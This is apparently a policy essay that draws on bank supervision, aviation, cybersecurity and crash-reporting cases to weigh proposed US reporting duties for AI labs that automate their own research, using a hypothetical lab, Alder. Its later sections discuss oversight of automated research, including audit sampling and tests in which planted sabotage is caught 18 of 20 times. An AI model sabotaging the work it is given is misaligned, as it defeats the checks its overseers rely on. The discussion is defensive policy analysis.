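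After Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the Federal Reserve released material it normally keeps confidential. In the *Preface* (2023) to its review of the failure, the Fed explains that it did so because the events were exceptional.

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day.

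Examiners had already recorded many of the weaknesses. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Six, from November 2021, concerned its ability to raise cash in an emergency. In three from May 2022, examiners criticised its board, internal audit and risk management. In November 2022, they told the bank its interest-rate risk models were unreliable. In mid-February 2023, staff briefed the Fed's governing board and named the bank as an example of a large firm with serious safety problems.

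The examiners were slow to act on what they knew. The bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but for years they gave it only advice. In August 2022, nine months after the six findings, they still rated its access to cash as satisfactory. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

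Staffing was part of the problem. About eight people supervised the bank until 2021, when it passed $100 billion in assets and a new team of about 20 took over. The Federal Reserve found no defined plan for the handover. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The new team hesitated to downgrade a bank that colleagues had just rated satisfactory. The people who checked the examiners' work also missed the problems, and in 2022 they rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong".

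Officials still disagree about the underlying cause. In September 2026, Michelle Bowman, who leads supervision at the Fed, announced the first results of an outside review in *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank*. She said supervisors knew about the main weaknesses at least nine months before the bank failed, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (EconoTimes, 2026). The initial findings assess three earlier government reviews and add no new evidence, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026).

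Bowman thinks examiners lost sight of the serious risks among lesser ones. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve, she argued that dozens of findings had not produced effective supervision. A letter to her from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) stresses an earlier official's effort to soften the Fed's supervision. The list of findings partly supports both sides. At least a dozen of the 31 findings concerned computer systems and data security, while only one concerned interest-rate models. But the six about emergency cash were on the list for 16 months, so examiners had found a critical weakness and needed to act faster.

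Bowman's view is now shaping policy. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that two other federal bank regulators told examiners in August to focus on material financial risks. That could help examiners set priorities, but also lead them to ignore weak management until it shows up in a bank's accounts.

Publishing the examiners' findings might not have saved the bank. Its public accounts already showed large losses on its securities, and the harsh findings could have started the run sooner. The risk of a run is one of the best reasons for secrecy in banking, but it doesn't apply to Alder, which has no depositors.

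Failures also give a biased picture of supervision, because problems that examiners quietly fix never make the news. In a 2020 paper, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that banks ranked among the largest in their Fed district got more attention from supervisors than similar banks elsewhere. The banks that got more attention held safer loans, had steadier profits and grew no more slowly. Confidential supervision therefore seems to do some good on average, even though it failed badly in this case.

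### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Pilots and air traffic controllers know about near misses that no inspector would see, but reporting one can mean admitting a mistake. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

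The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA has received more than two million reports. It removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a database. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. It gives no such protection for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

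Danish air traffic controllers reported about 15 incidents a year before a 2001 law promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. In the first year under the law, they filed 980 reports. The law also made it an offence not to report certain incidents, so the promise of protection may not explain the whole increase.

Regulators don't necessarily act when they receive more reports. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Within weeks, federal investigators found years of warnings in voluntary reports and FAA data, including 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners since late 2021. The FAA restricted the helicopter route only after the crash.

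### Break-ins at the agencies

The US government used to require plants that held dangerous chemicals to report what they stored and how they guarded it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept these reports in an online system. In January 2024, an intruder broke into the system through a device made by Ivanti, days after CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's products.

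CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists what the intruder may have seen: surveys of the plants' chemicals, assessments of the plants' weak points, security plans, user accounts, and details of people the government had screened for terrorist links. For some people, those details included passport numbers (CISA, 2024).

The damage may have been small. CISA (2024) told the plants in a letter that it had found no evidence that anyone had taken data. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, it also said that the files were encrypted and that the intruder could not have reached the keys. But the plants waited five months for official notice, even though TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* reports that officials had been confirming the breach to journalists since March. Congress had also let the programme's legal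 authority expire in July 2023, and CISA was still storing information about the plants' weak points half a year after it lost the power to inspect them.

Confidential bank information has been exposed too. In February 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, learned that an intruder had got into its staff's email. The OCC (2025) said the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that the intruder had been reading email for more than a year, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back on what they sent the agency electronically. A breach can therefore also disrupt later reporting.

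Since July 2026, the bank regulators have tried to keep fewer copies of banks' most sensitive documents. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026), examiners can instead read these documents at the bank or on its computers, or accept a summary. The same approach would suit Alder's training methods, which a regulator might need to read but would rarely need to keep. The regulators also promised to tell banks within 72 hours about a breach of their information. Pape (2026) observes in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious breaches within 36 hours.

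Encryption and keeping fewer copies won't stop officials from mishandling information. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the central bank had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries" (Campbell 2026, *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information*).

### China's 48-hour rule

A government can keep a report secret and still misuse it. Since September 2021, China has required software makers to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. The ministry may therefore know about a flaw well before anyone has fixed it.

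*China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, concludes that China's Ministry of State Security uses security flaws reported to the government for spying. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced a possible route in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank. They found that an office of the ministry and a military contractor had access to the reports.

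The evidence that intelligence services have access to the reports is strong, but the evidence that they have used particular reports is weaker. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) says Microsoft judged in 2022 that China was probably stockpiling flaws. Microsoft had seen Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws in the reporting rule's first year, but the increase could have other causes. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes how China also gets flaws from hacking contests and private contractors. The number of attacks that began with a compulsory report is unknown.

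China also appears to have punished a company for how it reported a software flaw. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of programs, and alerted the volunteers who maintain it. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022).

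### Crash reports with the story removed

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars and advanced driver-assistance systems. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may mark three fields as confidential. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) lists them as the software version, whether the car was driving in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened.

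Without those fields, an outsider might learn that a car hit a cyclist in Austin but not what the car was trying to do, whether it should have been driving itself there, or whether the company has since changed the software. Through 2025, Waymo's reports usually described the crash, while Tesla withheld nearly all of its descriptions. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* warns that even the number of crashes is hard to compare, because a company whose cars send back more data finds out about more of them.

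NHTSA can read the redacted fields, so false reports are a bigger problem for it than redactions. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, after officials learned what the full video showed. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and it paid a separate $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. Officials could check Cruise's report against the video, and the equivalent for Alder would be its computer logs.

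NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rule in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash only because a car was towed. They can still keep the same three fields from the public. Consumer Reports (2026) objected in May to hiding the crash descriptions, which it said can help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. In 2026 the agency sought approval to collect the reports for three more years, with some modifications, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

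### Where confidential reporting worked

| | Who reads the reports | What they can do | What protects an honest reporter | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | FDA doctors and scientists | Stop a trial | Confidentiality; side effects are an expected part of testing | A list of most trials, and some results |
| Bank supervision | Full-time examiners | Mark down or restrict a bank | Secret findings and ratings | Totals for groups of banks |
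| Aviation near misses | NASA analysts, including former pilots and controllers | Warn the FAA and airlines | Anonymity and waived penalties | Many reports, without names |
| Automated-vehicle crashes | NHTSA engineers and investigators | Investigate and order recalls | Three confidential fields | Most other details of each crash |

Expert staff and legal powers were not enough at Silicon Valley Bank, where the Fed's examiners could keep collecting evidence instead of deciding. The FDA has an advantage because its staff must decide within 30 days, after which a trial begins if the agency does nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services is in a weaker position than either agency, because SB 53 doesn't require it to respond to a developer's quarterly summary or let it order the developer to change anything.

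People can also be less honest with a regulator that has the power to punish them. In aviation, pilots send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them, and a similar arrangement would suit an engineer at Alder who had accidentally given an agent too much access. Offering the company the same protection would be riskier, because Alder could then make a reckless decision and escape the penalty by reporting it. It would therefore be worth excluding deliberate violations, as the pilots' scheme does.

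Some public record is also necessary, and its definitions have to stay the same for readers to interpret changes in it. The Fed publishes the share of large banks that it considers well managed. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this share was roughly 80% for banks with more than $100 billion in assets, up sharply from 2024. But the Fed had changed how it rates banks, so readers can't tell how much the banks had improved. If an AI regulator changed how it counted automated experiments, it would need to publish figures using both the old and new methods for at least a year.

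## How would a reporting duty be written and checked?

California's Office of Emergency Services can read a developer's quarterly summary but can't order the developer to change anything. Several proposals in Washington would give a federal agency more power, and one would also make developers report how much of their research is done by AI. None seems to have become law by early December 2026. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October and was then out of session until after the midterm elections, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

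### What each proposal would require

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the proposal that deals most directly with research progress. It copies the schedule that US securities law sets for listed companies, which publish accounts every quarter and announce major events within days. Each developer would file a confidential quarterly report on the automation of its AI research. If automation shifted materially between filings, the developer would have to report the shift within four business days of discovering it.

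The filings would rely on figures that an outsider could audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. A company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work AI had done, could only supplement these figures. The company would also report how much of the AI's output a person had examined, and whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge it. Each filing would have four categories, but the public would get summaries from only the one covering safety, evaluation and oversight, along with a yearly report of combined figures. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late October that the group's framework would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

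The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan US House bill from July, is closer to the state laws. Every three months, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so Alder could again describe its new model accurately without mentioning that it chose most of the experiments. The bill's rules on incidents are stronger. Loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would have had more trouble arguing that it didn't need to report the attack on Hugging Face.

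Within Commerce, only staff with a specific need to know could read the quarterly summaries, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive them. The summaries would then have readers whom the president can't dismiss, but hackers could steal copies from as many as 50 more offices. Developers would publish their safety frameworks, risk assessments of new models and redacted audit reports. The summaries would stay confidential, but the bill explicitly exempts only independent assessors' reports from public records requests, so the summaries would have to rely on the general exemption for commercial information.

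Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, would rather companies published their automation figures voluntarily. They argue that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general science already, and that the public's interest in each company's automation outweighs the commercial cost. They think the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June bill, would work well for reports to government. It would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. That requirement would probably have alerted officials to Alder's model in March. But the trigger depends on what a model can do, so Alder might not have to report again when AI's share of decisions about which experiments to run rose from 55% to 85%.

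OpenAI's June blueprint would have CAISI test frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI couldn't block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Companies would also publish how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement. There is no agreed way to measure that, and CAISI would work out the method with the companies it was measuring. Khan thinks the reports would need a fixed list of contents, a schedule, somebody to settle disputes over redactions, and a complete confidential copy for a regulator.

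In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed public risk reports every six months, covering four risks, including automated research. A reader of the public version alone should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who had seen everything. That would be hard to achieve, given how much evidence Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment. The reports would have to cover an internal model only if it was substantially riskier than the models available to customers.

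Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, relies on outside evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department would need a judge's approval to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, though he thinks it handles automated research better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft.

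| | Americans for Responsible Innovation | FRONTIER Act | Institute for Progress | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train above 10^26 operations and spend $100 million a year on training | Developers above 10^26; quarterly summaries only from those with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Nobody, for automation figures; frontier companies, for risk management | Frontier developers; threshold undefined | Developers above 10^25, with $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending |
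| When | Quarterly; four business days after a material change | Quarterly; 72 hours after an incident | When companies choose, for automation figures | Testing before release; reporting schedule undefined | Every six months and at major releases; 15 days after an incident |
| Who reads the detail | Federal regulator | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | Mostly the public | CAISI tests the models | Independent evaluators |
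| What the public sees | Safety and oversight summaries; yearly totals | Frameworks, model reports, redacted audits | Most information | Frameworks and redacted reports | Redacted risk reports; evaluators' reviews |
| What government can do next | Inspect, demand more reports or issue an emergency order | Order another assessment or suspend a model | Advise companies and senior officials | Test a model but not block it | Ask a court to block a model (October draft) |

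The FRONTIER Act's definition of who must report is flawed because officials could raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a capable model needs. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes starting from the same figure but requiring the regulator to review it on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

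### Checking the answers

Alder could mislead a regulator by filing false figures, or by filing accurate ones that omit something important. Auditors are much better at finding false figures than omissions, because they can compare the figures with records.

Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. An auditor could pass Alder without asking about automation if its framework didn't mention it. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it.

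The company would choose and pay the assessor, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require officials to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But the bill would also shield assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone could prove wilful misconduct.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners and let private firms help only once enough of those firms were qualified. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. This is better than Anthropic's October draft, under which developers could pay evaluators who had certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects such evaluators to compete to offer the "least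 bothersome audits".

Examiners who work inside the company can notice things that nobody thought to put on a form. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a permanent team of these examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. It would rotate the team's members and restrict moves between the team and the companies. Rotation makes examiners less likely to become too friendly with a company, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors lost time when a new team took over, so a regulator would need to replace examiners one at a time.

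CAISI would also need to hire staff to check the reports. Fist and colleagues ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, enough for the 184 staff they want, and think that responding to fully automated research would probably take much more. If a third of those staff worked on reports from five developers, each developer would have about 12 people assigned to it. Silicon Valley Bank had about 20 supervisors when it failed, and they still acted too late. Fist and colleagues reasonably put more weight on CAISI's independence than on its size, and want it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

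Some of their other ideas would make it harder for CAISI to check reports. They want it to fund safety work at the companies and to advise on export controls for AI products. An agency with those jobs might hesitate to criticise a project it had funded, and companies would have good reason to fear what its resident staff passed on.

### Samples and chip-hours

An examiner doesn't have to read everything. If a share *p* of Alder's review records is false, the chance that *n* records picked at random include none of the false ones is

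**(1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If 5% of the records are false, a sample of 60 will miss all of them less than 5% of the time. If only 1% are false, the same sample will miss them all more than half the time, and the examiner will need about 300 records for the same confidence. The examiner has to pick the records from a complete log, because Alder could otherwise leave out false ones. A sample also can't show whether a reviewer who clicked "approve" had read the code, so the examiner would have to ask some reviewers to explain their decisions.

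Officials could also check a filing against the company's total computing power, which is hard to hide. Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips, which could run for about 218 million chip-hours from April to June. If Alder usually keeps its chips busy 90% of the time, its filing should account for about 197 million. If it lists only 150 million for customers, training and research combined, officials should ask what the chips were doing for the other 47 million. They could check the number of chips against purchase records and electricity bills.

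This would expose a large hidden project, but not a false label on the experiments Alder reports. The total is the same whether Alder says people or AI started them, so examiners would still need to sample the job records. Better technology might eventually automate some of this checking. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the industry to develop verification tools together and build a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify, but a law passed soon would have to work without those tools.

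### Employees and penalties

An employee may know that a filing is false long before an examiner checks the record that shows it. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including an Alder engineer, report an incident confidentially. But officials wouldn't have to read the report, and the bill has no section protecting whistleblowers, so it wouldn't stop Alder from firing the engineer. The separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report legal violations, security flaws or dangers to the public. Anthropic's proposal would also require anonymous internal reporting channels and ban contracts that stop staff from going to the authorities.

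This kind of protection would be more useful alongside a duty to report research progress. If Alder were required to disclose that its model now ran the experiments but failed to do so, an engineer would have a violation to report.

The FRONTIER Act would impose much heavier penalties than California does, up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. But the bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers the public reports that accompany new models, not the confidential quarterly summaries. The general federal law against lying to officials would still apply to the summaries, and Congress could easily extend the bill's ban to cover them.

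The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would penalise a company for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but not for correcting its own mistakes in good faith. No developer would face a penalty "for a truthful disclosure alone", which leaves room to penalise misconduct that a disclosure reveals. If Alder truthfully reported that its reviewers spent three minutes on each change, examiners could investigate and penalise Alder if they found that it had broken its own framework.

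The FRONTIER Act addresses another fear, that a company could report a danger to one part of the Commerce Department and another part would then take its product off the market. To restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, officials would have to use the bill's emergency procedure, which requires written reasons and a hearing. They couldn't use export controls for that purpose, although they might still use them if they gave a different reason.

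### Companies that would rather not know

All these checks work better on existing figures than on tests the company never ran, and a duty to report bad results gives the company a reason not to test.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has the best answer to this, because Alder would have to answer the same questions every quarter and couldn't reply that it hadn't measured. Its rule for sudden changes is weaker. The four-business-day deadline starts when the company discovers a material shift, so a company that checks once a quarter can delay discovering it. The law could instead start the deadline when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the shift, and require companies to calculate the main figures at least monthly. Anthropic's June framework similarly allows the deadline for reporting an incident to start when a company has facts that would lead it to reasonably believe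 one has occurred.

California asks for a summary of "any" assessment. The FRONTIER Act does slightly better, because a developer would have to send a summary of "an" assessment every three months, which implies that it must do one. The department would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks that describe those assessments, but the bill would not require the department to include research automation.

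Under OpenAI's plan, companies would have little to measure until CAISI had finished the methods. Fist and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by letting companies keep their automation figures private, so a company would lose nothing by collecting them. But the government would then learn about bad results only if the company volunteered them or CAISI's resident staff happened to see them.

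### Alder's report, from discovery to decision

Suppose the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation is law, and Alder's model takes over most of the research on Friday, March 20.

That afternoon, a manager sees that the model chose more than half of the week's experiments. The process can already fail at this step, because Alder may not record who chose each experiment. The manager might also dismiss the figure as a blip, understandably, since early claims about Mythos Preview's research didn't hold up.

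From Monday to Wednesday, Alder's lawyers argue about whether the shift is "material". The blueprint leaves such details to regulators. If their rules are vague, Alder can say the model took over gradually and no single week's change was large enough to report. A numerical rule would prevent this, for example by requiring a report whenever a main figure has moved by 15 percentage points since the last filing. It would produce some false alarms, so the company should be able to mark a figure as provisional and correct it later.

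Alder files on Thursday, March 26, nine days earlier than a 15-day deadline would require. The report gives the new figures and lists any steps that Alder's safety framework required in response. A hacker could steal the report, or Alder could bury the important figure in 200 pages of attachments.

The system is probably most likely to fail after a report is filed, when someone has to read it. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review every developer's report, but neither it nor the blueprint sets a deadline for responding. A reporting law could borrow the idea of the FDA's 30-day limit and give the regulator ten working days to record whether it will close the matter, ask questions or send examiners, and why.

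Suppose it sends examiners in April. They take a random sample of experiments and reviews, talk to the staff, and repeat the test in which Alder plants sabotage. They might lack the expertise to understand the answers, or find that Alder has deleted the logs. If all goes well, they confirm that AI chooses about 55% of the experiments, that reviewers spend 12 minutes on each change, and that Alder catches 18 of 20 sabotage attempts.

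Those results wouldn't justify an emergency order. Under the blueprint, such an order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional suspension of up to 45 days, followed by renewable orders of up to 90 days, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A regulator with only emergency powers would have no way to act on worsening reviews.

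The blueprint does offer a middle option. Every framework must address automated research as a risk, with thresholds and responses that meet a federal minimum. If Alder's framework required people to approve every large training run once AI chose half the experiments, the regulator could enforce that rule in April without proving an emergency. It could also demand monthly reports, so that officials would see review times falling during the spring instead of learning about it from the second-quarter filing on July 30.

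### Cost, competition and foreign developers

Companies would pay for record-keeping and audits, and their engineers would spend time answering questions. The figures should cost little to produce, because a company needs to know how it uses its computing power in order to run the business. Planted-sabotage tests and resident examiners would cost more. Even so, the $84 million that Fist and colleagues want for CAISI is less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic alone spent on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026.

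Small competitors are a more serious concern, because an audit costs a start-up a larger share of its income. Khan warns that audits and pre-release tests could work like a toll on any company trying to reach the frontier. A pure reporting duty is a much smaller obstacle, since nobody has to wait for approval. Spending thresholds also help. For example, a start-up that trained a very large model but spent only $80 million that year would fall outside the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to file an ownership statement and pay a fee before building or running a frontier model, but officials would have no power to refuse a complete statement.

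Established companies could still gain an advantage by helping to write the questions. If CAISI designed its measures with today's leading companies, it might choose ones that suited how they work and missed what a newcomer was doing. The regulator should therefore publish draft questions for comment, even if the answers are confidential.

Federal law could also weaken the reporting duties that states already impose. On enactment, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on AI risk disclosure and incident reports. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to create its reporting system, so California's filings could stop months before the federal ones began. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft of the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its treatment of state laws would make it do more harm than good. A proposal from Americans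 for Responsible Innovation would avoid the gap by letting a federal filing replace a state one only where the federal rule is at least as protective.

No American law could make a laboratory in China open its logs to CAISI. Opponents can fairly say that US companies would carry a burden their foreign rivals would not, and that officials would still miss part of the frontier. But reporting doesn't require US companies to slow down, and knowing how far they had automated their research would help officials judge what a foreign laboratory might soon do. For foreign laboratories, Fist and colleagues want better intelligence collection, and talks with China on guidelines and ways to verify them.

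An American company could also try to avoid the duty by moving its research to a foreign subsidiary. The FRONTIER Act includes affiliates' revenue and AI spending in its test for which companies are large, and its emergency orders would bind those affiliates. But its reporting section doesn't specify whether a developer must report research that an affiliate does with the developer's models. Congress could fix this by requiring the parent company to report on all the research it controls, including research run on chips abroad.
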